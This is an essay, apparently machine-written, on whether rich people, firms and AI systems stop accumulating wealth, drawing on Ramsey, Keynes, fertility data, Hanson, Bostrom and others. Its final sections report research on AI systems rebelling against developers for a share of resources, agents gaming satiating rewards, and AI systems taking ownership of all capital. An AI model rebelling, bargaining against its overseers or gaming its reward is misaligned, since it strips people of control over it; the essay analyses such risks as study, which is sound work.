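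Richer people save a larger share of their income. In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes estimated that saving rates in the United States ranged from less than 5 percent of income in the poorest fifth of households to more than 40 percent in the richest twentieth. Part of such a gap could come from people saving the extra money from an unusually good year. But richer households still saved a larger share when the economists estimated long-run income from education and earnings in other years.

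In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), Christopher Carroll argued that the richest households save more than they would if they only wanted to fund their own or their heirs' future spending. The simplest explanation, he concluded, is that they want wealth for its own sake or for the power and status it gives them. In his model, wealth is a luxury, so people devote a growing share of their resources to it as they become richer.

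Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, works out what such a taste does to saving. In an economy that has stopped growing, people in his model hold on to wealth up to the point where:

discount rate = interest rate + yearly value of owning another pound

The last term is how much yearly spending a person would give up for the satisfaction of being a pound richer. Suppose a woman has a discount rate of 5 percent. If she cares only about spending, she will run down her savings whenever the interest rate is below 5 percent. But suppose she also likes being rich, and owning another pound is worth 2p a year to her when her wealth equals 25 years' spending and 5p a year when it equals ten years' spending. She will then keep 25 years' spending at 3 percent interest, and will still keep ten years' spending at zero interest.

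The abundance of capital that Keynes predicted would reduce the fortune of a person who wants wealth for its own sake, but she would still want a fortune. Wanting wealth for itself does not mean wanting it without limit, and a certain amount would content her. If she wants wealth for status, that amount will rise as other people get richer.

Keynes knew about these motives. In a 1919 passage that Bibow quotes, he attributed the thrift of the nineteenth-century rich partly to a taste for "the power which investment gave them". In 1936 he defended money-making as a fairly harmless outlet for people who might otherwise turn to cruelty or the pursuit of personal power, and proposed letting them continue for smaller rewards. Bibow doubts that the outlet is harmless in the United States, where rich people can spend their money on political influence.

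Large fortunes may also give their owners a practical reason to keep saving and investing. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, point out that if full-time attention to investments raises the return by five percentage points, the owner of $1 billion gains $50 million a year and the owner of $10,000 gains $500. In their model, a small minority ends up with all the capital and manages it full-time, even though everyone has the same tastes. Norwegian records support the idea that richer people earn higher returns on the same kinds of asset, but Swedish records suggest that they mostly earn more by taking more risk.

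Fortune (2026) reports that the wealth of one group of very rich people has grown by 8.7 percent a year since 2000 after inflation, compared with 4 percent for "everyday millionaires". Over 25 years, wealth grows about eightfold at the first rate and less than threefold at the second. These figures include gains in share prices, and newcomers may have joined the group, so the growth does not show that any particular person chose to keep accumulating wealth.

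Some very rich people do stop accumulating wealth. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion during his lifetime, kept around $2 million and lived in a rented flat. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that he would give away nearly all his wealth by 2045. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon in her divorce, had given away about $26 billion by the end of 2025.

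The Giving Pledge, which Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies estimated in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that the original American signatories had given away about $206 billion. But 32 of them were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 percent after inflation, or about 6.7 percent a year. The growth figure leaves out anyone who gave away enough to stop being a billionaire, and the others can still keep their promise when they die. Even so, most of those 32 would have had to give far more each year to keep their fortunes from growing.

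Money can also keep accumulating after it is given away. The institute estimates that about 80 percent of the $206 billion went to private foundations, which can keep it invested. American law generally requires them to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, so a foundation that earns more than that can keep growing after its founder decides he has enough.

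## What happens when some stop accumulating and others do not

When some families stop adding to their wealth and others carry on, those who carry on own a growing share of the total. On the last page of his 1928 paper, Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ in their discount rates, and asked how much each would own once everyone's wealth had stopped changing.

### The thrifty and the improvident

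A family that discounts the future at less than the rate of interest keeps saving until it reaches Bliss, where more wealth is no use to it. A family that discounts at a higher rate than this spends its capital, then borrows until interest on its debts takes everything beyond what it needs to stay alive. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

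Suppose that 10 families out of 100 are thrifty, that Bliss costs £5,000 a year, as in Ramsey's table of enjoyment, and that nobody can live on less than £150. The thrifty families would receive £50,000 between them and the other ninety £13,500, so the thrifty tenth would have almost four-fifths of the income.

The thrifty eventually stop saving only because Ramsey assumed that a limited income could satisfy them completely. Without that assumption, they would keep saving for as long as the return on capital exceeded their discount rate.

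The division also depends on inheritance. Just before this case, Ramsey worked out one in which people care nothing for their heirs. They save while they are young and spend everything before they die. Patient people then own more than impatient ones, but they leave nothing to their children, so the gap does not widen from one generation to the next.

### Three families with a million pounds each

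Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which a 10 percent rise in spending adds the same enjoyment however rich a family is. Wants then have no limit, and a family's spending grows each year at the return on capital minus its discount rate. If capital earns 4 percent, a family that discounts at 1 percent raises its spending by 3 percent a year, while one that discounts at 5 percent cuts its spending by 1 percent a year. If both start with the same spending, after a century the first spends about 55 times as much as the second.

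To spend as much at the start, however, the patient family would need five times as much wealth, because a family with these tastes that lives on its capital spends a share of it each year equal to its discount rate. Each of the three families in the table has £1 million and no other income. The middle family spends exactly what its capital earns, so it has stopped accumulating.

| Discount rate | Spending in the first year | Wealth after a century | Spending after a century | Share of the three families' wealth |
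|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £10,000 | £20.1 million | £201,000 | 93.6% |
| 4% | £40,000 | £1 million | £40,000 | 4.7% |
| 5% | £50,000 | £370,000 | £18,400 | 1.7% |

For the first forty years, the patient family lives on less than either of the others. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, points out that such an outcome is fair in one sense. Families that begin with equal wealth and earnings have no reason to envy each other's plans, since each could have chosen any of them. This reasoning does not extend to their great-grandchildren, who did not choose which family to be born into.

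### One owner of everything

In the table, the return stays at 4 percent no matter how much the patient family saves. If the return instead falls as capital accumulates, it keeps falling until it equals the discount rate of the most patient family. Every other family has a higher discount rate, so it runs down its capital.

Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that in such an economy, whatever each household owned at the start, the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time and the others live on their wages. Robert Becker had shown in 1980 that this is the only permanent arrangement if households cannot borrow. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if people can borrow freely against their future wages, everyone but the most patient eventually consumes nothing, because they owe all their earnings to creditors.

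A finite time can still be very long. If two households discount the future at 1 percent and 1.1 percent a year and have logarithmic utility, the more patient one will take nearly 700 years to reach twice the other's spending. The proof also requires households that live forever, never change their patience and correctly foresee all future wages and returns.

In models where time moves in steps, such as a year at a time, the most patient households need not end up with all the capital. Mitra and Sorger describe one example in which impatient households keep regaining some capital, and another in which even the most patient household repeatedly has none. According to *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker and colleagues found in 2014 that the economy settles down if a larger capital stock always raises the largest income any one household could have. This condition can fail if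 extra capital reduces the return very steeply, as in Ricardo's example of owners who invest more and end up with less income. These exceptions disappear when households can adjust their plans continuously, so they are a weak reason to expect impatient families to stay rich.

A household that owns all the capital can receive only a small share of income. Suppose that capital wears out at 5 percent a year and that a third of output goes to its owners before they replace what has worn out. If the most patient household discounts the future at 1 percent a year, it saves until the return on capital, after depreciation, is 1 percent. As the only owner, it then receives about 8 percent of the economy's net income. Wages are 29 percent higher than they would be if the most patient household discounted at 5 percent, because each worker has more equipment.

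Impatient workers therefore gain from other people's saving, as long as more capital still raises wages. A family that lives on the income from its capital does much worse. The middle family in the table would see its income fall from £40,000 to £10,000, even though its £1 million was intact. People who stop saving but keep working have some protection against other people's accumulation, but the leisured were supposed to stop working too, which would leave them with much less.

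### Why others keep some capital

No country has a single owner of everything, and economists have several explanations. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people can keep some capital when the population is growing. In their model, newcomers arrive with no wealth, and the people already there do not provide for them. Because the newcomers need equipment to work with, the return on capital stays above the discount rate of the most patient people, so somewhat less patient people may also find saving worthwhile. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can help bring this about. But a stationary state has no population growth, so less patient people would lose this protection there.

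Impatient heirs can also break up fortunes. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) assume that people leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. If half of all heirs are patient, only one fortune in sixteen passes through four patient heirs in a row. Patient people are still richer on average, but nobody ends up owning all the wealth.

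Patience may depend on wealth, too. Hayashi surveys several models in which people become less patient as they consume more, so that patient and impatient families can coexist in a steady state. Hayashi considers it more realistic that wealth makes people more patient, and proposes a model in which families pay to acquire patience, for example through education, and lose it if they neglect it. Families that start with enough patience and capital invest in both and grow richer forever. Families that start with too little stop investing in patience, save less and eventually lose what they have. Richer Americans have been found to save a larger share of their incomes, which fits this account, although they could also be saving because they like being rich.

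On balance, the theorems are better evidence of which way ownership moves than of where it ends up. Differences in patience shift wealth towards more patient people, but spendthrift heirs and new arrivals spread some of it out again.

### Selection for work and saving

Savers can also gain ground by having more descendants. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) concluded that in a population that grows to the limit of its resources, the tastes for work and saving that spread are those that lead people to act as if they valued the well-being of every later generation as much as their own. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that such people follow the "golden rule" of saving, the rate that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

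People with these tastes do stop accumulating. If they saved more than the golden rule requires, replacing worn-out capital would use up more than the extra capital produced, and they could support fewer descendants. So this kind of selection favours people who work and save as much as it takes to support the largest possible population, rather than those who accumulate without limit. The result is a stationary state, but one much closer to what Malthus feared than what Mill hoped for.

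Actual saving does not match the prediction very well. If the owners of capital receive a third of output, the golden rule requires a country to save a third of its output before allowing for wear. North America saves much less than this, and East Asia somewhat more. Hansson and Stuart expected harsh environments to select for people who like to work and save, and suggested this was why regions with hard winters escaped Malthusian conditions first. Their guess is interesting, but those regions differed from others in many ways, and Collins notes that a Malthusian would expect the most productive places to be the most crowded.

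Stefanski and Trew (2019) offer some evidence that selection for patience has continued. They cite findings that patience persists in families and that patient people tend to have more children, and infer that average patience should have risen over time. They use this rise to help explain why safe interest rates have fallen over thousands of years. Rising patience can hardly explain the fall in the neutral interest rate after the early 1990s, because that fall took less than a generation.

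### Families that stopped growing

This kind of selection works only if people use their resources to have more children. Malthus thought they would wherever they had enough to eat, and he used America as his example. Chamie (2026) reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* that the American total fertility rate has fallen from 3.65 in 1960 to about 1.6. This rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if a given year's birth rates persisted. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population without immigration.

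The table compares that replacement level with recent figures, for 2024 in the European Union and 2025 elsewhere. The American figure is a Wall Street Journal calculation that To Vima (2026) reprints. The European figure comes from Cyprus Mail's *EU birth rates fall to lowest level since 2001* (2026), and the Asian figures come from Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

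| | Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with its parents' |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | 75% |
| European Union | 1.34 | 64% |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 41% |
| South Korea | about 0.8 | 38% |

The decline in fertility has spread far beyond rich countries. IFFS, whose online atlas uses United Nations data, counts 130 of 237 countries and territories below 2.1 children per woman in 2023, up from none in 1950. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity is now probably below replacement for the first time. They examined trends in 236 countries and found 219 negative and none levelling off. According to Aris, they expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

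Mill hoped that people would limit births enough to keep the population steady. They now have even fewer children than that would require, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would bring fertility back to the replacement level. But people who have fewer children have mostly kept working and saving, so accumulation has continued even where population growth has ended.

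### Whether large families will take over

The next generation descends only from people who have children. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, argue that this will eventually raise birth rates again. They assume a heritability of 0.3, which means genetic differences account for 30 percent of the variation in family size. Studies of twins and relatives in countries with low birth rates mostly give figures between 0.2 and 0.4.

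Suppose women have 1.6 children on average. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the average child comes from a family with 2.6 children, because large families contain more of the children. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation's average moves three-tenths of the way from 1.6 to 2.6, to 1.9. A generation later it reaches 2.2. Collins and Page replace the United Nations' assumptions about low-fertility countries with this mechanism and project a world fertility rate of 2.21 at the end of the century instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

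The record so far goes against this forecast. By the same arithmetic, the average rises by 0.3 per generation whatever level it starts from, or by about 0.14 in fourteen years. Eurostat's *Fertility statistics* gives the European Union's rate as 1.57 in 2010, so it should have reached about 1.7 in 2024, but it was 1.34. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins and Oliver Richards suggested that a recent rise in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery. Europe's rate did climb from 1.43 in 2001 to 1.57 in 2008, but it later lost the whole gain.

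Fourteen years is only half a generation, and inheritance could still be raising births while something stronger lowers them. Collins and Page themselves warned that cultural changes could speed up or delay the rise in fertility. One of them, replying on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, accepted that it is a fair question whether fertility will return to above the replacement level.

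A more basic objection is that many children of large families choose small ones. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) gives an example with two types of women. One hundred high-fertility women have 120 daughters, but only 96 of those daughters (80 percent) have large families themselves. One hundred low-fertility women have 33 daughters, about 8 of whom switch to large families. Daughters in this example tend strongly to follow their mothers in family size, yet the population shrinks in the long run by a little over 1 percent a generation.

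The outcome is sensitive to how many daughters have large families like their mothers. If 85 percent of the high-fertility women's daughters did, there would be 102 such daughters instead of 96, and the population would eventually grow. A community of 1,000 people would grow to more than 3 million after ten generations if its women averaged five surviving children and nine-tenths of those children kept to the same way of life.

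That community would have to resist changes that have affected almost everyone else for some three centuries. The same research note finds falling fertility in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and whether they live in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but both groups' fertility fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

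Small families also spread by example. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds that a country is more likely to begin a decline in fertility when nearby and culturally similar countries have already begun one, even after allowing for income. For now, children from large families are adopting the small-family norm fast enough to outweigh the higher birth rate of large families. A single group could reverse this if its birth rate stayed high and its children remained in the group, but this would take a long time.

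The growth of wealth is harder to stop in this way. A daughter who wants only one child immediately slows the growth of her family line, but a fortune keeps growing when an heir merely loses interest in it. And a company or foundation has no heirs who might squander what it owns.

### Losing share and losing a livelihood

After a century, the middle of the three families in the table still spends £40,000 a year. Its share of the total has dropped from a third to less than a twentieth, but it can still buy everything it could before if prices and the return on its capital have not changed.

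A family that stops accumulating could still lose its livelihood if it needs something in fixed supply. Suppose the family has an income of £40,000 a year and rents its home for £10,000. If richer families bid for the same land and rents rise by 3 percent a year after inflation, the rent takes the family's whole income after 47 years. This is Ricardo's argument about landlords applied to a city. It does not apply to clothes or refrigerators, because producers can make more of them. A family that owned its home would be safe from rising rents, and could gain by selling and moving somewhere cheaper.

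Taxes could remove that safety. A yearly 1 percent tax on a £300,000 home starts at £3,000, but if the home's value rises 3 percent a year, the tax exceeds the family's income after 88 years. The family might then have to sell to someone who had kept accumulating.

Taxes could also protect people who stop. An annual tax of 3 percent on the patient family's wealth alone would keep its fortune at £1 million. People who have stopped could vote for such a tax if they were the majority. Public ownership would give them another form of control. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016) find that when exhaustible resources such as oil are privately owned, the most patient people determine how fast the economy grows in the long run, whereas the person of median patience determines it when the public owns the resources and votes on how quickly to use them up. Either remedy would fail if the rich could move their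 wealth abroad or buy enough influence to prevent it.

A majority at home has no power over a foreign country, which is why Mill made his exception for national safety. Countries seem to differ in patience, as families do. *Cross-country variation in patience* finds that countries with more patient people tend to earn more abroad than they spend there, year after year, and so build up foreign assets. This is a correlation, but one the theory predicts. If a country stopped saving, foreigners might buy up its companies and land. Its citizens could restrict such purchases by law, unless the buyers' governments were strong enough to object.

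A country that stopped growing while others continued would have a shrinking share of world output, and a stronger rival could then take the rest of what it had by force. Even guarding against this would be expensive. Suppose two equally rich countries each spend 2 percent of their output on defence, and one stops growing while the other grows by 2 percent a year and keeps spending the same percentage. To match its rival's spending, the country that stopped would need about 5 percent of its output after fifty years and more than 14 percent after a century. Its people could still live well on the remainder, but it would shrink each year the rival kept growing.

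## What the record implies for advanced competitors

People in rich countries went on accumulating long after they had several times what their great-grandparents lived on. It is tempting to conclude that future states, firms and AI systems will also go on, however rich or capable they become. In steps, the inference is:

1. People in rich countries became several times richer and did not stop accumulating.
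2. They had reasons to carry on that still more wealth would not have removed.
3. Advanced competitors will have the same reasons.
4. No agreement, law or physical limit will stop them.
5. Advanced competitors will therefore keep accumulating indefinitely.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, but the historical record supports only the first of them at all well.

### From rich people to other agents

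People have kept accumulating capital, as shown by the rise in the world's net saving as a share of output since 1980. But they have not used their wealth to have larger families, a situation the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Natural selection had always favoured people who left more descendants, but mostly by making them enjoy sex and bringing up children, and few people want as many descendants as possible. A competitor can therefore emerge from a long contest for growth without wanting growth for its own sake. But Bostrom, like Collins and Page, expects selection to favour larger families again if technology and society stay as they are.

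The record also contains fewer independent failures than the number of forecasts suggests. Ricardo built on Malthus, Mill built on Ricardo, and Keynes helped Ramsey with his proof. Several wrong forecasts that share premises are not much better evidence than one. All of the forecasts also concerned one species, humans, during two centuries of unusually fast invention.

Working hours are still falling in many countries, which counts against the idea that people will never take much leisure. The weak response of hours to pay since 1950 suggests that they will fall slowly and still be about 10 a week after a thousandfold rise in output per hour. But machines can keep producing while their owners rest, so a ten-hour week need not end accumulation.

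Some of the reasons people kept seeking more wealth may not apply to AI systems. Becker and Rayo think humans evolved to compare themselves with their neighbours and to tire of what they have. AI systems did not evolve this way, although training on human writing might give them similar tastes. They could also act for people who have these tastes. If a woman who wants to be richer than her neighbours has an AI system manage her fortune, the fortune can grow as fast as if the system shared her ambition.

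Selection applies much more widely than human tastes do. Firms, states and AI systems that reinvest more will outgrow those that reinvest less, just as patient families do, whatever the people in charge enjoy. But the failed forecasts are hardly evidence of selection. Keynes's forecast went wrong within two or three generations, too soon for patient families to have replaced the rest, so the case for selection has to rest on theory and other evidence.

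### Hanson on long views

Robin Hanson expects planning to lengthen until those who care about the distant future, and can plan for it, have enough of a competitive advantage to dominate. His *Long Views Are Coming* describes history as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures to control that future, although almost all of them act only on the near term. A predator plans part of a chase. Farming cultures needed a lot of selection before people could plan a year ahead and save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations now manage modest plans over a few years but do badly with longer ones.

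He welcomes this. He thinks the world's biggest problem is that people neglect the long run, for example by tolerating avoidable risks of extinction. He calls the change a "race to the top" because each nation, firm or family gains by learning to look further ahead, without waiting for an agreement. If people cannot learn to do this, he suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting competition reward those that plan best. He admits he is uneasy about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people, but he fears that the alternative is permanent neglect of the future.

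Ramsey's savers take the longest view possible and still intend to stop accumulating at Bliss, so a long view does not by itself imply endless accumulation. But if competition rewards organisations for how well they grow their assets, as in one of Hanson's examples, any that began to spend would lose ground to the others. Owners who always put off enjoying their wealth, like Keynes's purposive man, might then come to dominate.

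Hanson gives the evidence against his own prediction in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. Financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so a patient institution could have bought influence over the future cheaply. Suppose an institution starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, roughly $60 billion today, spends nothing, and earns 5 percent a year while the world's wealth grows by 3 percent. It will own a tenth of the world's wealth after about 360 years. The Catholic Church and Oxford University are much older than that, and neither owns close to a tenth.

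Hanson also notes that projects costing over a billion dollars usually run late and lose money, and that families who grow rich tend not to pass on the habits that made them rich. Religions and ideologies are an exception, because they make sacrifices now to teach the young and win converts. He considers three explanations for why institutions have not saved more.

**Genes still rule.** A child has half of each parent's genes, so selection should lead a parent to value a benefit to her child about half as much as the same benefit to herself. With thirty years between generations, this is a discount rate of about 2.3 percent a year. An AI system that makes exact copies of itself would have no such reason for impatience. (A reader of Hanson's post objected that ageing explains human impatience better, but software need not age either.)

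People reason badly about the long term. Their plans fail, and they are liable to waste or steal whatever a group sets aside, so successful groups may have learned to prefer gains that are harder to steal, such as converts and children. If AI planned better, this explanation would weaken. But a fund's owners would still have to trust its AI managers for centuries, and outsiders could still seize the fund, as Henry VIII took the land that English monasteries had built up over hundreds of years.

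**Cultures learn slowly.** Hanson leans towards the explanation that cultures have found ways to serve the distant future in a few areas, such as religion, but have no general method of making long plans. The same could be true of AI systems for some time, because even a very fast thinker has to wait fifty years to see how a fifty-year plan turns out. But once one system had found a method that worked, others could copy it.

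The absence of a dominant saver is good evidence about human institutions so far, but much weaker evidence about AI systems, which would lack the genetic reason for impatience and might plan better.

### Competition and postponed leisure

If competitors that never rest take over, they may have no use for leisure. In Bostrom's 2004 scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest workers do nothing but drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy music, jokes and dancing partly because these helped their ancestors show off their health or status. Future competitors might have more efficient ways to prove their quality, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on designer suits to judge borrowers.

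The danger is greatest with minds that can copy themselves, such as AI systems or "uploads" (computer emulations of human brains). Malthus might be right about them, even though he was wrong about rich people. If uploads doubled in number every month while the economy doubled every year, income per upload would fall to about a two-thousandth of its starting level within a year, unless the cost of running new copies stopped the growth sooner.

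Hanson applied this reasoning to Keynes in a 2012 blog post, *Keynes’ Forager Future*. He complained that Keynes did not seem to consider that nations would keep competing for rank, or that individuals would work full-time for the same reason. Hanson expected any leisured age to last only until people found a way to increase population faster than wealth. He thought uploads would make this possible within a century or two.

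Bostrom describes two ways leisured beings could lose to rivals. The rivals could take their resources until the leisured died out, or the leisured could keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. He considers even the second, milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported more meaningful lives. A family that kept its house and free time might reasonably disagree. But Bostrom doubts this outcome would last, since powerful rivals could rob the leisured or get governments to pass laws against their interests. He argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will turn out well, and does not predict any of these outcomes.

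Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, argued in 2012 that competitors could put off their leisure with very little disadvantage. He imagined two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, while the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. Both can send out self-copying probes, and the first civilisation needs to add only an instruction to start creating good lives after the race is over. Shulman suggested that carrying this instruction might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would leave it a hundredth of a light year behind over a distance of ten billion light years.

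This works only if the race ends, because if there were always more territory to claim, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome. Shulman relied on the expansion of the universe to end it, since expansion puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. The probes would also have to keep their instructions unchanged, which error-correcting codes should make much easier for machines than for living things. After they stopped expanding, they would have to defend their territory, and Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help with that.

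Competitors on one planet have no such distances between them, and no obvious final prize after which they can safely stop competing. Shulman's argument is still useful on Earth because it implies that competition need not remove the desire for leisure from agents willing to wait for it. An agent's saving is therefore poor evidence of what it wants, because one that reinvests everything today may want to accumulate forever or may plan to stop much later and enjoy leisure.

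Bostrom returned to the subject of leisure twenty years later in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely, govern it well and no longer need to work, and he asks what they would do all day. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the shallower problem, which a culture of hobbies, arts and conversation could solve. The deeper problem is that machines would make almost all human effort unnecessary, including exercise and study. Keynes had dreaded a milder form of this problem. Bostrom's replies include intense pleasures, challenges that AI designs for people, and the idea that loving what is good can give a person's life meaning even if they cannot add to that good.

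The book also addresses Keynes's forecast. According to Readsome's summary, *Deep Utopia*, it gives reasons why people might keep working even in an age of abundance. New needs such as life extension could remain expensive, and people who want to do as much good as possible would always find more to do, a motive Keynes also allowed for. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds that land and goods bought for status would remain scarce.

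*Deep Utopia* is much less informative about whether such an age would last. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia* describes its subject as a future in which AI has ended most competition for resources, but anyone forecasting leisure would first have to explain how that competition would end. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, complains that Bostrom raises the possibility of population growth driving wealth back down, then leaves readers unable to tell whether the problem has a good answer.

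### Goals that a limited amount can satisfy

An AI system whose goal is to prove one particular theorem needs only a limited amount of computing power, while one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another factory. We cannot tell from the record of human working hours which kind people will build, but researchers studying AI goals have begun to examine how each would behave.

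Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI system that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole universe if it rebels against its developers. If every additional planet is worth as much to the system as the last, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. Forethought, a research organisation, therefore recommends training AI systems to value wealth in roughly this way, where w is the system's wealth in dollars:

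u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first $100 takes the system 63 percent of the way. Another $100 adds about 1 percent if it already has $400, and almost nothing if it has $1,000. If the system assigns a 51 percent chance to people paying it what they promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperation to a 50 percent chance of the universe. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to about ten cents a day.

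Such a system resembles Ramsey's savers who approach Bliss but never reach it. It would still accept another dollar if it cost nothing. It has a strong reason not to risk what it has but little reason to stop reinvesting it, so the formula does more to prevent rebellion than to end accumulation.

Modest wants would not guarantee good behaviour either. Forethought warns that a much more cautious system might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394. A system that was almost certain of winning would also rebel, because no promise of payment could be as reliable. Forethought therefore sees such promises as a way to deal with AI systems before they become that powerful.

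Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should give AI systems the things they want that are easy to provide, as long as the systems are not caught behaving dangerously. For example, developers can give a high score to a system that wants one from its grader. The essay compares this to feeding people so that they have no need to steal. But if a system's unwanted motivation is mostly a desire for high scores and partly a desire for power, satisfying the first may leave it free to concentrate on the second. Developers may also struggle to find out what a system wants. The essay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when the method was tried on it.

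*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on artificial agents whose reward works like the relief of hunger. An agent whose drive falls from 10 to 2 earns a total reward of 8, so its total can never exceed its starting drive. On different tasks, the agents still learned to get the feeling of satisfaction without doing what their designers wanted. Capping an agent's total reward therefore does not determine how it will try to get that reward.

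Two other papers from 2026 disagree about how likely unlimited goals are. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* warns that training AI on the idea of endless growth, rather than the idea of enough, could lead a superintelligent system to treat people as resources for its own expansion. It recommends "satisficing", which means accepting a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* considers a dangerous single-minded maximiser very unlikely, partly because it would have to evaluate an impossibly large number of possible plans. That is a fair objection to a perfect maximiser, but accumulation doesn't require such evaluation. For example, a trust whose founding document requires it to reinvest all its income will keep growing without comparing any plans for using the money.

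Limited goals are also less likely to keep an AI system from seeking more resources when it has rivals. A system that could do everything it wants with one data centre would still need more resources for defence each year if a growing rival could seize that data centre, like the contented country in Mill's exception.

Customers could also favour ambitious systems by running more copies of whichever ones make the most money. Forethought argues that cautious systems could be about as useful as others, since people are also cautious about money and still do useful work for pay. If so, a company that employed only easily contented AI systems could still reinvest all its profits for as long as its owners wanted more.

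### Who would own the capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a late-2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a world in which machines can do all the work, so adding capital no longer lowers its return. They conclude that, without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, invested for long-run growth and committed themselves and their heirs to carrying on. The theorems on patience lead to a similar result, but in them the return falls until even the most patient family stops saving.

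Trammell and Patel expect that family trusts will more often stop spendthrift heirs from breaking up fortunes, and note that AI systems may be much better than people at committing to a policy. A founder could then appoint an AI trustee that would refuse his great-grandchildren's requests for money forever.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that capital can grow without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers require for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. Suppose AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, and savers require 4 percent. Capital then has to earn more than 34 percent for anyone to add to it. If scarce land or energy reduces the return to 33 percent, accumulation stops.

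Albrecht is right that nobody has shown that returns will stay high enough forever. But his 4 percent is a typical figure for human savers, and selection could reduce it by moving wealth to more patient owners. An AI system with no impatience would keep adding chips until the return fell to 30 percent. Accumulation might still end, but later and with more capital, as Mill expected in a country of patient savers.

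Other critics doubt that people would own the capital. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment on the essay, predicts that the human share will fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of capital will appear quickly and AI systems will know more about them than people do. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems can own property, those that seek the best returns will end up with all of it. He also doubts that property rights would survive such a change, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

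These objections affect how much anyone can infer about the future from the human record. If people keep the capital, their tastes for rank and new goods still matter, as do their votes on how to tax it. If AI systems own it, the limits of their goals matter far more than the history of the working week. If nobody can rely on property rights, having enough is no reason to stop accumulating, because whoever falls behind may lose everything.

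### Stopping together

Competitors could still agree to stop, or accept laws that make them, as clerks competing for promotion might accept a legal limit on hours. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest a minimum spending requirement for individuals, like the one American foundations already face, to keep the fortunes of the most eager savers from outgrowing everyone else's. Mowshowitz objects that spending would be hard to define, and that owners might have to waste enormous resources to comply.

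Bostrom proposed in 2004 that governments could tax the most single-minded competitors and subsidise those that make time for worthwhile things. Laws partly determine which types prosper, so stable laws could keep leisured people from being displaced. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would start again among countries. Volkswagen's workers faced a similar problem when they gave up their 29-hour week. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with no independent rivals, could maintain such a policy permanently.

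An agreement between rivals depends on how far a cheat can get before the others notice. Suppose several countries agree to stop growing, and one secretly keeps growing for five years. At 2 percent a year, its economy will be about 10 percent larger when the others find out, and they can probably catch up. If its economy doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large, and the others may be unable to punish it.

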